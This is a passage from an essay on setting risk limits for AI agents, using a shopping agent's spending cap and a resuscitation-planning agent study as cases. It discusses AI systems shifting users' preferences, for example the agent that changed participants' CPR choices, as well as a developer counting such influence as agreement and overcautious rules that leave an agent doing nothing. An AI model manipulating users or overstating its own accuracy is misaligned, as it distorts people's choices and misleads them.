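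Infante and colleagues' deeper objection is that purification assumes each person contains an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts them. They ask the reader to imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but is otherwise just like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake when a cafeteria displays it prominently. Nothing in the description guarantees that SuperReasoner's choice would be independent of where the cake was. He could know everything about cake and still want it more when it is in front of him. Likewise, an owner with perfect information could find interruptions more annoying after seeing a suggestion of $500.

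*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification needs only structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and not procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. On this view, an economist can look for a coherent set of preferences without claiming that an inner agent has already worked it out.

This answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't help with the owner's two caps. She could coherently set all her limits around $50 or all of them around $500. Averaging the two caps gives $275, but if the company had suggested $50 and $1,000 and she had accepted both, the average would have been $525. Her supposedly latent preference would then depend on which amounts the company chose to suggest.

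The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more modest approach, which Infante and colleagues also discuss. It uses only rankings that stay the same however the options are presented, and it can exclude choices a person made while inattentive or poorly informed. For the owner, this would rank $500 above $50,000 but leave $50 and $500 unranked against each other. That seems to describe her preferences accurately, but the agent still needs a cap and has no basis in this ranking for choosing between $50 and $500.

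### Judging how the preference formed

Another reply is to stop looking for the preference the owner really had and to ask whether the system influenced her in an acceptable way. Kanwal and Tran develop this idea for AI systems in general. Their model treats a person's preferences and beliefs as things that change during an interaction, depending on what the system does and how it presents information. They propose five constraints on that change:

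- Inner coherence limits how far a system may set a person's immediate wants against her longer-term goals and values. An agent that keeps offering next-day delivery to a user who is trying to spend less would do badly on this.
- Reflective endorsement requires that she doesn't regret the outcome too much when she looks back on it.
- Bounded influence limits how far, and how fast, the system may shift her preferences.
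- Epistemic integrity requires that the system doesn't make her factual beliefs less accurate. A slogan that led her to overestimate the agent's reliability would violate this.
- Empowerment requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants, for example by preferring purchases she can return.

Reflective endorsement alone would not be enough. The person looks back with the preferences she has at the end, which the system may have shaped, and the owner would pass this test with either cap. Bounded influence is meant to prevent a system from succeeding by making people want whatever it does. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under a baseline:

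Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, π is the system's way of acting, π₀ is the baseline, E is the expected value, and d measures the distance between the two results. The constraint limits Δ at each moment and separately limits its total over time.

The choice of baseline can reverse which suggestion passes, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose users enter $90 on average after a suggestion of $50 and $270 after a suggestion of $500, and the company allows a shift of at most $50 from the baseline. If the baseline is an empty box, where users enter $120 on average, the low suggestion passes with a shift of $30 and the high one fails with a shift of $150. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. By analogy, the company could also reasonably use as its baseline a knowledgeable adviser whose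 clients choose $250 on average. The high suggestion is then only $20 from the baseline and passes, while the low one is $160 away and fails.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine the baseline or the tolerances, and that their five constraints are not the only defensible ones. They also accept that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Someone still has to judge which changes are improvements.

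Extreme caution doesn't avoid that judgment. Kanwal and Tran discuss a criterion by Carroll and colleagues that accepts a system's behaviour only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always satisfies this criterion, but almost any useful action could fail it. A shopping agent that followed it might never buy anything, because its owner could always come to wish it hadn't.

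Judging how a limit was obtained is more useful for ruling out bad methods than for finding the right limit. If the company suggests $500 because tests showed that it led to the most purchases, the company has acted wrongly even if the owner endorses her cap. If it suggests a figure at random, tells her so and shows her the consequences, it has treated her fairly, but her cap still depends partly on chance. That may be acceptable when she would be content with whichever cap resulted and can change it later.

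### Who decides when no limit passes

Sometimes no limit passes every test, but the agent still needs one. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of what an agent is to its user, which lead to different answers. A proxy agent represents the user, so it should copy her attitude to risk as closely as possible. An off-the-shelf tool helps her get results, and its developer fixes or tightly restricts its attitude to risk.

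The choice between the models depends partly on whether people care about risk for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver who discovers that her financial adviser made an extremely risky bet with her retirement money. The bet paid off, leaving her with slightly more than a safer investment would have earned. She has lost nothing she valued if her caution was only a means of getting money, but she has lost something if she also cares about not having people gamble with her savings.

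The proxy model makes most sense when an agent acts in the user's name. An assistant that writes a user's emails misrepresents her if it is much bolder than she is, even if the emails do no harm. The model's main weakness is that it needs an existing preference to copy. In the case of the two caps, a proxy would copy whichever cap the setup page had produced. It would also copy the risk-taking of a reckless user.

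With the tool model, the company offers a few settings and publishes how each has performed. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this with retirement funds, and cite an illustration from the broker Charles Schwab. From 1970 to 2014, $10,000 would have grown to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio, with a worst loss of 14%, and to $892,028 in an aggressive one, with a worst loss of 44.4%. A saver with no opinion about R can still have one about those figures. A shopping agent could have three settings, each listed with its average number of interruptions and the average cost of its mistakes.

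Offering users a few settings asks less of them and makes the consequences easier to see, but it gives the company more power because the company decides what "conservative" means and which options to leave out. The company may also earn more when users pick the bolder settings. A few settings also can't fit everyone.

### A proxy for decisions about resuscitation

The proxy model's difficulties are greatest when an agent makes grave decisions that depend on personal values. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype agent for advance care planning, in which people set out their wishes for medical care in case they later become unable to decide. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, trained the agent to decide for them whether doctors should attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped.

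Each participant told the agent which daily activities mattered to them, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to an illness that left them weeks to live. In each, they made their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation and its reasons. They could adjust their stated preferences between scenarios, and nine of the fifteen did.

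Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 87%. But in nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then changed their mind. If these nine are not counted as agreement, the rate falls to 75%. A developer who reported only the higher figure would be counting the agent's influence on people as evidence that it understood them.

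The influence may have been helpful. One participant said the agent gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling", and another felt that it was training her to plan properly. Under the five tests, the agent may have improved their knowledge or helped them state their reasons. But a fluent argument could have persuaded people of something they would not otherwise have believed. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning each participant a well-argued recommendation for or against CPR. If participants often came to agree with whichever recommendation they saw, their agreement would be poor evidence of what they valued.

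One participant's reasons show how easily a proxy could misunderstand the person it represents. She knew that CPR often fails, but she chose it in most scenarios because she wanted her family to know that someone had tried. An agent that saw only her choices might conclude that she wanted to live as long as possible, and might then ask doctors for other treatments she didn't want.

There is still a good case for such a proxy. Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies misstated patients' wishes about a third of the time. One participant's mother had said she wanted a quiet death, but in her last hours he panicked and told a doctor the wrong thing. An agent could have repeated her wishes. But participants disagreed about how much authority an agent should have. One would have trusted it over a doctor, others wanted a person to make the final decision, and one said his trust would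 depend on who owned it.

The study was small and used simplified scenarios. Participants knew they were training the agent, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered decisions without the agent's help, so some people might have changed their minds anyway.

### Cautious defaults

If neither the user nor her proxy can supply a limit, the company could choose a low one. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a general principle of this kind, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends: when we decide for another person, we should assume she has the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable, unless we know that her attitude is different, in which case we should use hers.

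In Buchak's example, a carpool driver finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to take them in that car, but doesn't need permission to repair the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to go without seat belts. Many people share the intuition that imposing a risk on someone needs more justification than sparing her one.

When the company knows nothing about a new user, the principle supports a low cap. A low cap is also practical because, as noted earlier, a user will notice a cap that is too low and can raise it. The principle can't settle which of the two caps the agent should use for the owner. The agent should use $500 if her endorsement of that cap counts as knowledge of her attitude, but $50 if it doesn't count because a different suggestion would have led her to endorse $50. The principle also doesn't define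 "reasonable", and without a definition the most cautious cap would be zero.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle covers the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A client has a real complaint if an overly cautious adviser makes her miss out on money she would have been willing to take risks for. In the Schwab illustration, a saver wrongly placed in the conservative portfolio would have ended up about $500,000 behind. A company that treats possible losses as worse than missed gains has already adopted a cautious attitude, so it can't use the principle as a neutral way to choose an attitude to risk.

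An overly cautious cap can also hurt an agent's user by wasting her time while giving her little protection. Suppose the owner puts the cost of an interruption at $3 because she is usually at work when the agent asks. A $50 cap that interrupts her ten times a month costs her $30 in attention and saves her an average of $9. If she stops reading the prompts carefully and her catch rate falls from 60% to 14%, about the rate in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the average savings fall to $2.10.

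### Required choices and fixed floors

Under required active choice, the agent doesn't start until the user has picked a limit. This prevents the company from benefiting when she overlooks a default, and it makes her think about the question at least once. In Halpern and colleagues' study, 61% chose comfort care on the form with nothing preselected, which was between the results for the other two forms. That figure may overstate support for comfort care, because the form listed it first and people tend to favour the first option.

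The main drawback of active choice is that people must give an answer they may not have. It can also shift the blame for a bad outcome to the user without giving her real control. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to ask for approval at the last second to avoid legal liability. They discuss a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car alerted its safety driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact, yet prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. They conclude that an approval is genuine only if the user has enough information and attention to judge the agent's plan.

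Developers or lawmakers can also set a fixed floor, a minimum level of protection that no user can switch off. A self-driving car might be built not to go 30 miles per hour over the speed limit, however much risk its passenger would accept. A floor for a shopping agent might prevent it from emptying the owner's bank account or from permanently deleting thousands of files without confirmation. Floors are easiest to defend when a mistake would be irreversible or would harm other people. They still work when every other method fails, because they don't depend on finding out what the user values.

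A floor also restricts people who know what they are doing. A photographer may have good reasons to let an agent permanently delete thousands of rejected pictures every night. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that restricting informed users for their own good is controversial, and that how much risk counts as reckless depends on the situation. A rule that made sense for an unreliable agent may also stay in force long after agents have improved.

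A floor can apply to information instead of risk. American rules require company retirement plans to show employees each investment option's returns over one, five and ten years, next to a market benchmark and in a format that makes the options easy to compare. A similar rule for agents could require companies to show the measured error rate and the expected number of interruptions beside each spending cap. This would help users pass the knowledge test and still let them choose between a $50 cap and a $500 one.
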